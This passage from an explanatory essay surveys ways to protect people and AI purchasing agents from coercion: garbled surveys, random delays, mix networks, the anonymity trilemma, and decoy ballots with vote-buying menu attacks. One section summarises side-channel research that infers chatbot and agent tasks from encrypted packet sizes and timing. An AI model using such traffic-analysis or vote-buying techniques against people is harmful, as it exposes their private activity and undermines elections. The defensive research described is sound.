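*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) reports finding the main effect again in a community survey and a pilot experiment.

### What can the employer learn?

The employer can estimate how many workers complained without knowing which ones did. If a share p of workers answer "yes", the system records all of those answers as "yes", along with a fifth of the rest. The observed rate is therefore p + 0.2(1 − p), and solving for p gives

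p = (observed rate − 0.2)/0.8.

For example, if 30.8% of recorded answers are "yes", then p is (0.308 − 0.2)/0.8, or 13.5%. Boudreau and colleagues got this estimate for threats when they combined all the garbled versions.

A single record reveals much less. Suppose 1,000 workers take the survey and 57 of them report physical harassment. The system also turns about 189 of the other 943 answers into complaints. Of the resulting 246 recorded complaints, only 57, or 23%, come from workers who answered "yes". The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for the estimates by Boudreau and colleagues.

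| | Workers reporting, direct questions | Workers reporting, garbled questions | Records showing "yes" after garbling | Chance that a recorded "yes" is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 30.8% | 44% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 23% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% | 26.2% | 29% |

So even for threats, most recorded complaints are false. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests that an employer could respond to a recorded complaint by sending the manager to a training seminar or reviewing their work more thoroughly, but would need to investigate further before firing anyone. The employer can't see the true answers either, unless someone it trusts keeps a private record.

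An employer that waited for several complaints about the same manager before acting would have missed most cases at the Bangladeshi plants. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. That share was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats.

Waiting for corroboration can also change what witnesses say. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a person who may commit several offenses, each with its own witness. If punishment is severe and a court convicts when it is likely enough that the defendant committed at least one offense, potential offenders avoid committing several at once. Someone who has witnessed one offense then has less reason to expect other witnesses to come forward, and complaining alone is dangerous if it doesn't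 lead to a conviction. In the model, reports become uninformative and offenses frequent. A milder punishment can improve both, and judging each accusation separately also avoids the problem. This is another reason to be careful about attaching drastic consequences to unverifiable complaints, though the model concerns witnesses whose reports aren't garbled.

### What does the noise cost?

Garbling makes estimates less precise. If the system decides independently for each worker whether to force a "yes", an employer needs about five times as many respondents to estimate physical harassment as precisely as it could with honest answers to direct questions. For threats it needs about three times as many. (These multiples are original calculations from the estimated rates.)

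Boudreau and colleagues reduced the need for extra respondents by fixing the number of forced answers in advance, at two in every ten. The total noise is then almost constant, so the employer can easily subtract it. Under ideal conditions, the employer needs only about a quarter more respondents than if everyone answered directly and honestly. But this version protects workers less if the records leak. Someone who sees three complaints in a group of ten, and knows that the system forced only two, can tell that at least one worker actually complained.

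The noise also puts workers who answer "no" at risk, because each has a one in five chance of having a complaint recorded anyway and could face retaliation for it. And since the system adds the noise, workers have to trust that it follows the announced rule.

Hard garbling offers little protection against bribes. The system never changes a "yes", so a recorded "no" proves that the worker said "no". A manager who wants to buy silence can pay the worker only if the record shows "no", at the same expected cost as with direct answers. To prevent this, the system would have to change some "yes" answers too, and so lose real complaints. The employer in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model gets the same effect by ignoring half of all complaints, so a manager can't treat the lack of an investigation as proof of silence.

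### Why did so little noise work?

A "yes" is always recorded as a complaint, and a "no" is recorded as one 20% of the time. So d is 0.8, far above the target of 0.1 for the purchasing agent. Reports of physical and sexual harassment roughly tripled with garbling, even though it would have raised the harm needed to silence a worker by just 25% if only the condition d × L ≥ c mattered.

One explanation is that retaliation depends on how sure the retaliator is that the worker complained. In the model Boudreau and colleagues use, garbling helps a worker in two ways. First, it makes silence less safe, because the system may record a complaint anyway. This reduces the benefit of staying silent by a fifth, which is the effect that d measures. Second, it makes a recorded complaint weaker evidence. For physical harassment, the chance that a recorded complaint is real falls from 100% to 23%, because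 real complaints are rare enough that false ones soon outnumber them. If a supervisor won't punish someone on a 23% suspicion, or colleagues won't shun them for it, the worker is much safer than d suggests.

A supervisor could still punish everyone with a recorded complaint. On a team of 53, about the average at these plants, that would mean punishing 13 workers instead of 3 to be sure of reaching those who reported physical harassment. A supervisor who has to meet production targets may be unable to punish that many. The condition for threats leaves out this limit. It assumes a coercer will carry out any punishment up to some maximum, however often it falls on people who obeyed.

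In the whistleblowing model, the result depends heavily on how much the manager loses by retaliating. In the numerical example, corruption stops even though d is 0.45. If the manager lost only a tenth as much, the employer would have to intervene 22% of the time without a complaint, which lowers d to 0.28. If the manager lost nothing, he could silence the witness whenever a complaint made an intervention any more likely.

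The same reasoning can relax the target for the purchasing agent. Suppose the company buys through the distributor, obedience is worth 50 to the bidder, and a smear campaign costs the bidder 5 for every 1 of damage to the company. Sales fail to rise a third of the time if the agent obeys and two-thirds of the time if it refuses, so d is one third. To outweigh the agent's cost of 10, the bidder has to threaten damage of 30, and it must carry out the threat a third of the time even if the agent obeys. That costs the bidder 50 on average, the full value of obedience. With any more noise, the bidder would lose money by making the threat.

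If the campaign costs the bidder only as much as it costs the company, d has to fall to about 0.09 before threats become unprofitable, so the original target of 0.1 is about right. A company can use much less noise if it knows that retaliation is expensive for the coercer. Without information about the coercer's costs, it can't safely relax the target, because a coercer who retaliates with software may spend very little.

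However, the experiment is weak evidence about determined coercers. Nobody is known to have threatened these workers over the survey, and any leaks they feared were hypothetical. The firm received only overall results, so the experiment tested the first step of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's rule, getting people to complain, but not the second, scaling up enforcement.

The survey's wording may also explain part of the effect. Workers in the garbled versions heard that the system made it safe to report an issue, and some may have trusted this without understanding the mechanism. Boudreau and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Right after the garbled questions, all workers were asked directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the wording had simply made the garbled group more trusting, they should have been more likely to say "yes" to this question too,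 but they were not. Only 8.8% of the garbled group got either of two comprehension questions wrong, and the effects remained when Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those workers' answers as "no".

A larger trial should help settle this. Boudreau and colleagues planned to survey 5,377 workers between December 2025 and February 2026, comparing direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%, with more similar assurances of safety across the groups. At a rate of 1%, d is 0.99, and a recorded complaint of physical harassment would still be about 86% likely to be real if 5.7% of workers reported it. If the lower rate works as well as the higher one, workers can't be responding to the actual amount of protection. They may value any deniability at all, perhaps because someone who saw a leaked record would know that the survey used garbling but not at what rate. The trial's registry entry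 (Boudreau 2026), last updated in January, lists no results.

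## What do random delays hide, and what do they cost?

A random delay makes every record late but keeps it true, unlike garbling, which protects a worker by making some records false. Delays suit a company that needs its agent's orders filled exactly, because the company still gets whatever the agent chose. A delay therefore doesn't weaken the agent's influence the way the weighted lottery did.

Suppose the distributor shows suppliers each order for their products as it arrives, without the customer's name. The bidder can tell when each customer's agent connects to the distributor. The company's agent connects at 9:00 and another customer's agent at 10:00. If an order for the bidder's product appears at 9:01, the bidder knows the company's agent placed it. But if the distributor holds each order for a random time before showing it to the supplier, an order that appears at 15:20 could have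 come from either customer.

A common choice is an exponential delay, under which an order that is still waiting is always equally likely to leave in the next minute, however long it has waited already. If the mean delay is m, an order waits longer than a time t with probability e^(−t/m). Now compare two possible starting times separated by a gap g. Only an order from the earlier time can appear within the gap, and it does so with probability 1 − e^(−g/m). At any moment after the gap, an order from the later time is the more likely one to appear. The bidder's best evidence is therefore whether the order appears within the gap, so

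d = 1 − e^(−g/m).

Here d measures how well the bidder can tell the two starting times apart. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes a mean delay of about 9.5 times the gap. The table shows what this means for customers who connect an hour apart. (The calculations for purchasing in this section are original arithmetic.)

| Mean delay | d for a one-hour gap | Orders that wait more than a day |
|---|---|---|
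| 1 hour | 0.63 | almost none |
| 5 hours | 0.18 | 1% |
| 9.5 hours | 0.10 | 8% |
| 20 hours | 0.05 | 30% |

Even a long exponential delay leaves an outcome that reveals whose order it was. With a mean delay of 9.5 hours, the company's order appears before 10:00 about 10% of the time, and the other customer's never does. A bidder could offer a bribe of 100, payable only if an order appears before 10:00. It would expect to pay 10, no more than if it could see everything.

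Passing each order through three exponential delays in a row makes the giveaway much rarer. If the delays average about 8 hours in total, d is still 0.1, but the company's order appears before 10:00 less than 1% of the time. The bidder would have to offer about 1,500 to buy cooperation on that evidence alone.

### How relays mix messages

Anonymous messaging systems called mix networks work in a similar way. Piotrowska, Hayes and colleagues (2017), in *The Loopix Anonymity System*, describe one designed for email and instant messaging. A message passes through it in three steps:

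1. The sender's software picks a path through several layers of relays and draws a separate exponential delay for each relay.
2. The software pads the message to a standard length and wraps it in layers of encryption, one for each relay. Each layer contains the delay that its relay should apply.
3. Each relay removes its layer, waits for the stated time and passes the message on.

A message looks different when it leaves a relay, so an observer can't match it to an incoming message by content or size. Timing doesn't help much either, because whenever two messages are waiting in the same relay, each is equally likely to leave first, regardless of which arrived first.

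Piotrowska and colleagues found that a relay could handle more than 300 messages per second while adding less than 1.5 milliseconds of processing time to the deliberate delays. Messages took seconds to arrive.

Such short delays are useful only in a busy network. The average number of messages waiting in a relay is the arrival rate times the mean delay, so a relay that receives 300 messages per second and holds each for one second has about 300 waiting. A distributor that receives ten orders a day and holds each for an hour has about 0.4 waiting, so most orders would leave before another arrived. To keep an average of ten orders waiting, the distributor would need a mean delay of a day.

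Loopix users also send a constant stream of dummy messages, so that their traffic looks the same whether or not they are sending real ones. Even so, *Mixnets on a tightrope*, by Meiser, Das and colleagues, shows that the layout and routing of a mix network can leak information about its users, particularly when delays are short.

### What can't a delay hide?

A delay can't hide that something happened. If the company announces its awards publicly, delaying the announcement only makes the bidder wait to find out whether to carry out its threat.

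Delays don't hide the number of orders either. Suppose the other customer in the example chooses the bidder's product half the time. The bidder then receives one or two orders if the company's agent obeys, and none or one if it refuses. The count alone gives a d of 0.5, however long the delays are. Reducing d takes more customers or decoy orders.

A delay also cannot hide who acted if only one actor could have done it. If the company is the only customer that uses a particular part, an order for that part identifies the company no matter when it arrives.

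### The anonymity trilemma

A network can make up for short delays with dummy messages, but only to a point. In 2018, Debajyoti Das and colleagues proved the *anonymity trilemma*: a network can have at most two of strong anonymity, low delay and little extra traffic. Strong anonymity means that an observer's advantage over guessing becomes negligible as the system's security settings increase. (Formally, it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the security parameter.)

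According to *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe, 2020), the proof assumes that the observer controls the recipient of a message and watches the connections of two suspects, one of whom sent it. Time is divided into rounds, and every message arrives within ℓ rounds. In each round, a user sends a real message with probability p′ and a dummy message with probability β, so the total probability of sending is p = p′ + β. The proof also covers users who take turns sending.

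When the message arrives, the observer looks back over the rounds in which the sender could have sent it. If one suspect sent nothing in that time, the other must be the sender. A suspect who didn't send the message stays silent throughout with probability (1 − p)^(ℓ−1), so

d ≥ (1 − p)^(ℓ−1),

where d now measures how well the observer can tell which suspect sent the message. If users send something in 1% of rounds, ℓ must be about 230 before this lower limit on d falls to 0.1. If they send in 10% of rounds, about 23 rounds are enough. Ten times the traffic allows roughly a tenth of the delay.

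For strong anonymity, the trade-off takes a simpler form. Leaving out a term that becomes negligible, strong anonymity is impossible if

2(ℓ − 1)p < 1.

The allowed delay multiplied by the rate of sending must be at least one half. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee anonymity. For example, if users send in 1% of rounds, a delay of 51 rounds meets it, but d is still at least 0.6.

The original proof leaves out networks in which users coordinate. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) extends it to them. In these networks, several users each send a share of one message, and the recipient needs all the shares to read it but can't tell whose message it was. If every user sends a share of every message, strong anonymity is possible at any delay, but this takes an enormous amount of traffic. With fewer shares, the trilemma applies again. It also becomes stricter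 if the observer controls even one relay, because then no fixed number of rounds is enough for strong anonymity, even as the security settings increase.

Kuhn and colleagues found that the trilemma's overhead applies even when the goal is only to hide which message came from which sender, and the observer knows how often each person sends. Hiding how often people send adds even more overhead, because every user has to send at least as many messages as the whole network delivers. With 100 users, each real message needs at least 99 dummies.

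These results assume an observer who only watches. Ando, Lysyanskaya and Upfal (2020), in *On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks*, consider one who can also block messages. If blocking one person's messages stops someone else from receiving any, the observer learns that the two are communicating. To prevent this, each participant in a network like Loopix must send or relay, on average, a number of messages that grows faster than the logarithm of the security parameter. Kuhn and colleagues calculate that the trilemma requires more traffic than this, although Ando and colleagues present their limit as the tighter one.

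A company protecting its purchasing agent may not need this much delay or extra traffic. Strong anonymity is meant to survive repeated observation by someone who already knows a great deal, whereas a d of 0.1 may be enough to defeat a single threat. Kuhn and colleagues argue that some of the assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and Das, Diaz and colleagues (2024), in *Are continuous stop-and-go mixnets provably secure?*, note that it is hard to keep everyone in a real network in synchronized rounds. But the distributor example still shows the basic trade-off, since a quiet channel needs either long delays or extra orders.

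### What did relaying cost Ethereum's validators?

In the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, computers called validators vote on new blocks of transactions and sometimes propose them. They follow a public schedule divided into 12-second slots. An attacker who learns a validator's internet address can flood it with traffic just before its slot, which could force it to miss a block.

*Techreport* (2026) tested hiding these addresses with Tor, an anonymity network that passes each message through three relays but adds no deliberate random delays. The experiment ran on an Ethereum test network in October 2023 and measured how long votes took to arrive.

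| | Direct connection | Through Tor | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 864 ms | 1,102 ms | 238 ms |
| Ten validators sharing a machine | 878 ms | 1,492 ms | 614 ms |

Over 17 days, the validators missed only 0.23% of their votes. The measured delays are minimums, because the sending and receiving software ran on the same computer. A network that also held messages for random times would add more delay.

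Ethereum could tolerate the added delay, but Tor hid validators only partly. Whoever runs the first relay can see the validator's network address. If a burst of traffic leaves that address whenever a particular validator is due to act, the operator can link the address to that validator without watching the other end of the connection. According to *Techreport*, an attacker with 5% of the capacity of these first relays would have a 5% chance of identifying a given validator. The exposure could then last for months, because Tor users keep the same first relay for that long.

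The validator would have to wait a random time before sending each message, because with delays added only inside the network, traffic would still leave its address on schedule. By the formula for exponential delays, hiding which of two neighboring slots a message belongs to would take a mean delay of 114 seconds, or more than nine slots, for a d of 0.1. Validators earn less when their votes are late. A purchasing agent that always orders at its own fixed hour would have a similar problem, but it could easily change its schedule.

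### What does encrypted traffic reveal about AI systems?

Most AI agents send requests to a language model over the internet. Encryption hides the content of these requests, but an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi network can still see the size and timing of each data packet. A bidder with this access could tell when the purchasing agent was active, and perhaps what it was working on.

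In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted chatbot traffic reveals the topic of a conversation. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each *token* (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it. Encrypted packets are nearly the same length as the text inside them, so the stream has a recognizable pattern. McDonald and Bar Or recorded 28 models' responses to 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and to more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing.

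Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing on these data. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. With Mistral Large, classifiers scored 100% using sizes alone and at most 64% using timing alone, so random delays would have obscured only the less revealing data.

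McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defenses. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which benefited unusually little from them.

| Defense | What it changes | Score before | Score after | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each streamed piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data in each packet |
| Token batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in larger pieces |
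| Injected packets | Adds fake packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The results for padding come from live traffic, while those for token batching and packet injection come from simulations on recorded traffic. In the simulations, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models. Batching gave less protection in real services that already used it. Classifiers still scored 99% on two Qwen models that sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18. Injecting packets cut the score based on packet sizes from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini but hardly changed it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

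A five-point drop in a classifier's score can matter a great deal to someone searching for a rare topic. For GPT-4o mini, the score was 98.6% on OpenAI's own service and 93.4% on Microsoft's. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how a classifier would do if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering and it had to find a tenth of those. Every conversation it flagged on OpenAI's service would be a real match, compared with only 2.3% on Microsoft's. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the test data, but they help explain why McDonald and Bar Or think padding, which OpenAI and Microsoft have both adopted, probably makes the attack impractical for now.

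The purchasing agent would benefit less, because a bidder who has threatened one particular agent only has to interpret that agent's traffic, not search through 10,000 conversations. If the bidder thinks two explanations of the traffic are about equally likely, a classifier with a score of 93% would still be very useful.

Agents also have more distinctive traffic than chatbots, because they search, run code and wait for other software. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used encrypted traffic to identify which of five kinds of activity an agent was engaged in, and were right 94% of the time. They identified the agent itself, from a set of 50, with 87% accuracy.

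Teams of agents leak information too. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) tested teams of two to five agents on ten categories of task, including bargaining, coding and contract analysis. In some teams all the agents communicated directly, and in others a central planner coordinated them. An observer saw only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their language model.

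| What the classifier could use | Accuracy, agents in direct contact | Accuracy, central planner |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Workflow features only, without data volumes or packet sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic from one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

The workflow row suggests that padding wouldn't be enough to hide a team's task, because the order and timing of its steps would still be visible. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test padding or delays. They tried rewording prompts and varying the randomness of the model's output, but only against a classifier that identifies which model a person is using. Rewording cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, where guessing would again score 10%. They conclude that an effective defense has to reshape the whole traffic pattern.

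These experiments favored the observer, who had labeled examples of every task and knew where each one began and ended. All the teams used the same small model, and accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier had trained on teams with a different structure. The classifiers identified only the kind of task, so an observer could learn that an agent was bargaining but not whether it gave in. However, an agent that skipped its usual comparison of bids might produce a noticeably shorter exchange.

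### Which tasks can wait?

A company can limit the delay to its agent's final action. For example, the agent can compare bids at full speed and then hold the finished order for a random time. Someone watching its traffic may still learn that it made a decision at about 9:00, but can't easily connect that decision with an order that appears in the afternoon.

Random delays work for routine restocking. A company with a month's supply of paper loses almost nothing if its next order takes 9.5 hours to go out. They don't work when a stopped production line needs a spare part, a price expires in ten minutes, or an auction is about to close. They also work poorly in live negotiation, because the other side notices every pause.

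Some orders can wait, but only until a deadline. An exponential delay can miss that deadline because it has no upper limit. With a mean of 9.5 hours, one order in 20 waits more than 28 hours. The company could instead pick a delay at random between 0 and 10 hours, with every length equally likely. For customers an hour apart, this also gives a d of 0.1, with an average delay of only 5 hours. But if the other customer connects ten hours after the company, this delay hides nothing, because the two sets of possible order times no longer overlap and d is 1. With the exponential delay, d would be 0.65.

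The company loses by waiting on every purchase, whether or not anyone has threatened its agent. If it loses 1 for each hour of waiting, a mean delay of 9.5 hours means an average loss of 9.5 per order, almost as much as the 10 it would lose by giving in. If it loses 0.01 per hour, the same delay means an average loss of about 0.1.

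## How do decoy actions work, and when do they fail?

A company whose orders can't wait can hide them among fake ones. Unlike a delay, a decoy can also obscure how many orders an agent placed. Fake network packets hide encrypted traffic in the same way, but orders, messages and votes are harder to fake.

*Extending Helios Towards Private Eligibility Verifiability* (Kulyk, Teague and Volkamer, 2015) sets out what decoy ballots need in an online election. They must not affect the result, they must look the same as real ballots, and they must be numerous and unpredictable enough to conceal voters' actions. An election can meet all of these requirements at once, but this is much harder in other settings because an action that looks completely real usually has real consequences.

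### Empty ballots

Helios is an online voting system that publishes encrypted votes on a public bulletin board. If voters signed their ballots, anyone could check that only eligible people had voted, but anyone could also see who had stayed home. Kulyk and colleagues' extension, KTV-Helios, hides this by adding empty ballots beside each voter's name. The version that Bernhard, Kulyk and Volkamer, in *Security Proofs for Participation Privacy, Receipt-Freeness and Ballot Privacy*, analyzed in 2017 works like this:

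1. The board has a row for each eligible voter. To vote, a person posts an encrypted number that stands for a candidate.
2. An official called the posting trustee adds a random number of empty ballots to each row at random times. Each is an encryption of zero.
3. Every ballot comes with a proof that either the voter signed it or it contains zero. The proof doesn't reveal which, so the trustee can't slip in a real vote and an observer can't pick out the empty ones.
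4. After voting ends, the system adds up each row without decrypting the individual ballots. The zeros change nothing, so the encrypted total is the voter's own vote.
5. The system shuffles the totals, and officials test each one against the list of candidates. They discard any total that matches no candidate, without learning its value.

A coerced voter can use the same addition to cancel a vote. Someone who is forced to vote for A but prefers B posts a second ballot containing B minus A, and the row adds up to B. The voter can post the second ballot before or after the coerced one, so a coercer gains nothing by waiting until the last minute.

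An observer can still count the ballots in a row and see when each arrived. The trustee can make the times uninformative by posting empty ballots when people usually vote, perhaps using data from earlier elections. For the number of empty ballots, Bernhard and colleagues work through a geometric distribution. Before each possible empty ballot, the trustee stops with probability p and otherwise posts it, so the chance of exactly m empty ballots is (1 − p)^m × p.

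Suppose one of two voters cast k ballots and the other abstained. A row with fewer than k ballots must belong to the abstainer, whose row is that short with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If both rows have at least k ballots, the counts fit either explanation equally well, because the geometric distribution has the same lack of memory as an exponential delay. The observer's advantage is therefore

d = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

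For a voter who casts one ballot, d is simply p. Getting it down to 0.1 takes an average of nine empty ballots per voter, or 90,000 in an election with 10,000 voters. People who vote more often are easier to spot. With the same number of decoys, d is 0.19 for someone who casts two ballots and 0.41 for someone who casts five. Protecting the five-ballot voter to the same standard would take about 47 empty ballots per row. (The figures for decoys in this section are original arithmetic unless a source is named.)

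Even 90,000 empty ballots wouldn't slow the final shuffle, which handles only one total per voter. But the system has to check the proof on every ballot, so an attacker could slow it by flooding the board with extra ones. Kulyk and colleagues suggest limiting how many ballots each person can post in a row, while Bernhard and colleagues leave flooding to future work.

### Should decoys imitate real behavior?

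A companion analysis, *Security Proofs for Participation Privacy and Stronger Verifiability for Helios* by Bernhard, Kulyk and Volkamer, proves a more general rule. If the distribution of the number of empty ballots has a single peak, the observer's advantage in detecting one extra ballot equals the height of that peak. The trustee should therefore avoid making any one number of empty ballots much more likely than the others.

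This explains why Loki's dummy ballots exposed people who defied an order to abstain. According to Qiao and colleagues, the dummies were meant to match both when and how often voters cast ballots. Copying the timing makes sense, but copying the number gives the distribution of dummy counts a high peak when nearly everyone votes exactly once.

| Number of empty ballots | d for one real ballot | Average per voter | Most revealing rows |
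|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, p = 0.1 | 0.10 | 9 | No ballots: 10% of abstainers, no voters |
| 0 to 9, all equally likely | 0.10 | 4.5 | No ballots: 10% of abstainers, no voters. Ten ballots: 10% of voters, no abstainers |
| Poisson, mean 16 | 0.10 | 16 | Very short or very long rows, which are rare |
| Copied from Estonian voters | 0.95 | about 1 | One ballot: about 95% of abstainers, almost no voters |

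The rule that needs the fewest decoys at a d of 0.1 uses half as many as the geometric rule, but its lowest and highest ballot counts reveal whether the person voted. The geometric rule is weak against someone who pays people not to vote. This briber can pay only for rows with no ballots, offering ten times what abstaining costs the voter, and spend no more on average than if everyone's participation were public. Under the Poisson rule, an abstainer's row has about a one in nine million chance of containing no ballots. The briber could instead pay for rows with eight ballots or fewer, but would have to offer about 83 times the voter's cost.

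*VoteAgain* (2020) describes a protocol whose server adds dummy voters and dummy ballots without using random numbers, so that the published group sizes are the same whatever the real voters did. For example, suppose two people cast four ballots in total. If they cast two each, the server adds one dummy voter with one ballot and another with three. If one person casts one and the other casts three, it adds two dummy voters with two ballots each. Both cases produce groups of one, two, two and three ballots, so an observer can't tell from the sizes which one occurred. The server can do this because it adds the dummies after voting ends, when it knows what it has to hide. Decoys that have to appear alongside real actions can't be planned as precisely.

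### Who has to be trusted?

For KTV-Helios to hide who voted, Bernhard and colleagues assume that:

- the officials who decrypt the totals are honest (if several share the key, a majority must keep their shares secret);
- the posting trustee doesn't reveal which ballots are empty;
- nobody watches the connections between the voter, the trustee and the voting system;
- the bulletin board keeps every valid ballot it receives;
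- voters' devices work correctly and don't leak information;
- voters decide independently whether to take part;
- the observer doesn't have enough computing power to break the encryption;
- no voter tries to prove having abstained.

Several trustees can share the job of posting empty ballots, and then one honest trustee is enough to protect voters. But each trustee has to post enough empty ballots to protect voters without the others, so three trustees using the geometric rule would post 27 per voter instead of nine. A coercer might also threaten a trustee instead of the voter, since the trustee knows which ballots are empty.

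The last assumption rules out an important form of coercion. Kulyk and colleagues acknowledge that a coercer can force people to abstain, because voters can prove that they abstained by casting an invalid vote. A coercer could prepare an encrypted ballot containing a random number and make the voter sign and post it. The voter couldn't cancel the ballot without knowing the number, and any later ballot would be unlikely to bring the total back to a valid candidate.

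A bidder could trap a purchasing agent in a similar way by making it sign a contract that it can't cancel, since later decoys wouldn't help. Network connections would also be easier to watch at one company than across a national election.

### Decoys for sale

Empty ballots hide whether someone voted. Decoys can also waste a briber's money. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed this for elections in which only a random sample of citizens votes on each question. *Random-Sample Voting* (Chaum, 2022) describes the scheme, an earlier version of which dates from 2016.

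Each person in the sample receives a ballot by mail and votes online using codes printed on it. Anyone else who is eligible can request a decoy ballot, which looks the same but doesn't count. The election authority separately sends the requester proof that the ballot is a decoy, so the requester knows it is worthless but someone who buys the ballot doesn't. After the vote, auditors can check that the authority didn't count any decoys, without learning which ballots were decoys.

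Suppose people with real ballots won't sell for less than 100, and a real vote is worth 500 to the buyer. If only one in ten ballots for sale is real, the buyer will pay at most 50 for each. No one with a real ballot will accept that, so the buyer gets only decoys. Chaum proposes that the authority monitor the market and issue enough decoys to keep prices this low.

The authority's own records could still expose the decoys. An attacker could get passphrases from enough members of the election committee, or tamper with the computer they use. Getting passphrases should stop working once enough members erase theirs after the election. Someone who watches the mail can find out who received a ballot, but approaching those people is risky because some may have requested decoys to catch vote buyers. According to Chaum's website, a binding election at the Council of Europe used the technology, including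 decoys. This is evidence that the system can run, but not that it deters vote buyers.

The proof that a ballot is a decoy could help a coercer. Parkes, Tylkin and Xia, in *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* (2017), point out that people with decoys won't show this proof to a vote buyer, because the buyer would then refuse to pay. But if someone threatens to hurt them unless they vote a certain way, they may show the proof so that they're left alone. Anyone who can't produce a proof is then likely to have a real ballot. To protect against coercion, a company using decoy agents would need a deniable proof.

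### How far does a buyer's budget go?

Parkes and colleagues model a buyer who wants "yes" to win an election that "no" would otherwise win. The buyer can afford a fixed number of ballots, offers everyone the same price, and knows how likely each person is to vote "yes". The buyer therefore tries to buy from people who are likely to have a real ballot and vote "no".

The best defense is to give decoys mainly to the people the buyer most wants to target. Parkes and colleagues prove that the authority should distribute them so that every ballot in this group has the same chance of being a real "no" vote. If the authority aims for a 70% chance, 30% of ballots should be decoys among people certain to vote "no", and 12.5% among people who vote "no" 80% of the time, since 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. The buyer then gains nothing by targeting its firmest opponents.

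In simulations with 1,000 ballots in total, decoy ballots let an election withstand a buyer with about twice the budget it could withstand with real ballots alone. With enough decoys, the chance that a buyer changed the result fell below 1%. The authority may not want to decide who gets decoys, since this could look like taking sides. Letting people request them worked almost as well, assuming a buyer's strongest opponents would be the most eager to ask. Selling decoys at auction was less effective.

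Distributing decoys evenly can do harm. If the total number of ballots is fixed, each decoy replaces a real one, and the best defense against a buyer with a small budget is to use no decoys. In the simulations, evenly distributed decoys did help when the authority added them to a fixed number of real ballots.

Parkes and colleagues mention that economies of AI agents might raise similar problems, but don't model such an economy. Their result also depends on the buyer offering a single price.

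### A menu that separates real ballots from decoys

*Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2017) shows that a vote buyer can do much better by offering several prices. In the paper's model, each voter has either a real ballot or a decoy, and only that voter knows which. Voters with real ballots sell only for more than V, while voters with decoys accept any price above zero. The buyer knows how many real ballots each district has, and wants all the real ballots in some districts but not in every one.

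For example, take ten districts with 100 real ballots and 900 decoys each. V is 100, and the buyer wants the real ballots in any two districts. It offers everyone a choice between two options:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer picks your district | 100.01 | 20.02 |
| The buyer doesn't pick your district | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The sale then takes place in three steps:

1. Everyone chooses an option.
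2. In each district, the buyer divides the number of people who chose A by the number of real ballots. It picks the two districts with the lowest ratios and draws lots if there is a tie.
3. People find out their price and decide whether to sell. The buyer has to buy from everyone who wants to.

People with real ballots choose A, because 100.01 is the only price they would accept. People with decoys would like that price too, but they can expect more from B if everyone else with a decoy chooses B. All ten districts then have a ratio of exactly 1, each has a 20% chance of winning the draw, and B pays someone with a decoy about 4 on average. If that person switches to A, the district's ratio rises to 1.01, the buyer picks other districts, and the payment is 0.01.

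The price of 20.02 prevents people with decoys from all choosing A. If they did, every district would have a ratio of 10, and each person could expect 20.01. But anyone who switched to B would lower their district's ratio, which would guarantee that the buyer picked that district, and would receive 20.02. Gersbach and colleagues prove that the only stable outcome is for people with real ballots to choose A and people with decoys to choose B.

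The buyer can reduce the cost further by buying one district at a time, which lets it offer less for decoys. It can also split option B's price in two, creating a six-price menu. Option B then pays 99.99 if a district's ratio is low enough for the buyer to pick it without a draw, but only 0.03 if the district wins a draw. The 99.99 offer gives people with decoys a reason to leave option A, but the buyer never has to pay it because every district is tied in the stable outcome.

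| How the buyer gets 200 real ballots | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Paying one price for every ballot in two districts | 200,000 |
| Four-price menu | 56,000 |
| Four-price menu, one district at a time | 40,000 |
| Six-price menu | 20,000 |

With the six-price menu, the buyer pays hardly more than if there were no decoys.

### When does the menu work?

The buyer has to know how many real ballots each district has. An authority could randomize these numbers, which would force the buyer to rely on averages and overpay for some decoys. This would make the attack more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

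People also have to trust the buyer to follow the rules. Gersbach and colleagues suggest using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically. Their proof also assumes that everyone knows the buyer could afford to pay full price for every ballot in the chosen districts, which is 200,000 in the example. The menu therefore clearly saves a rich buyer money, but is less certain to work for the small-budget buyer that Parkes and colleagues had in mind.

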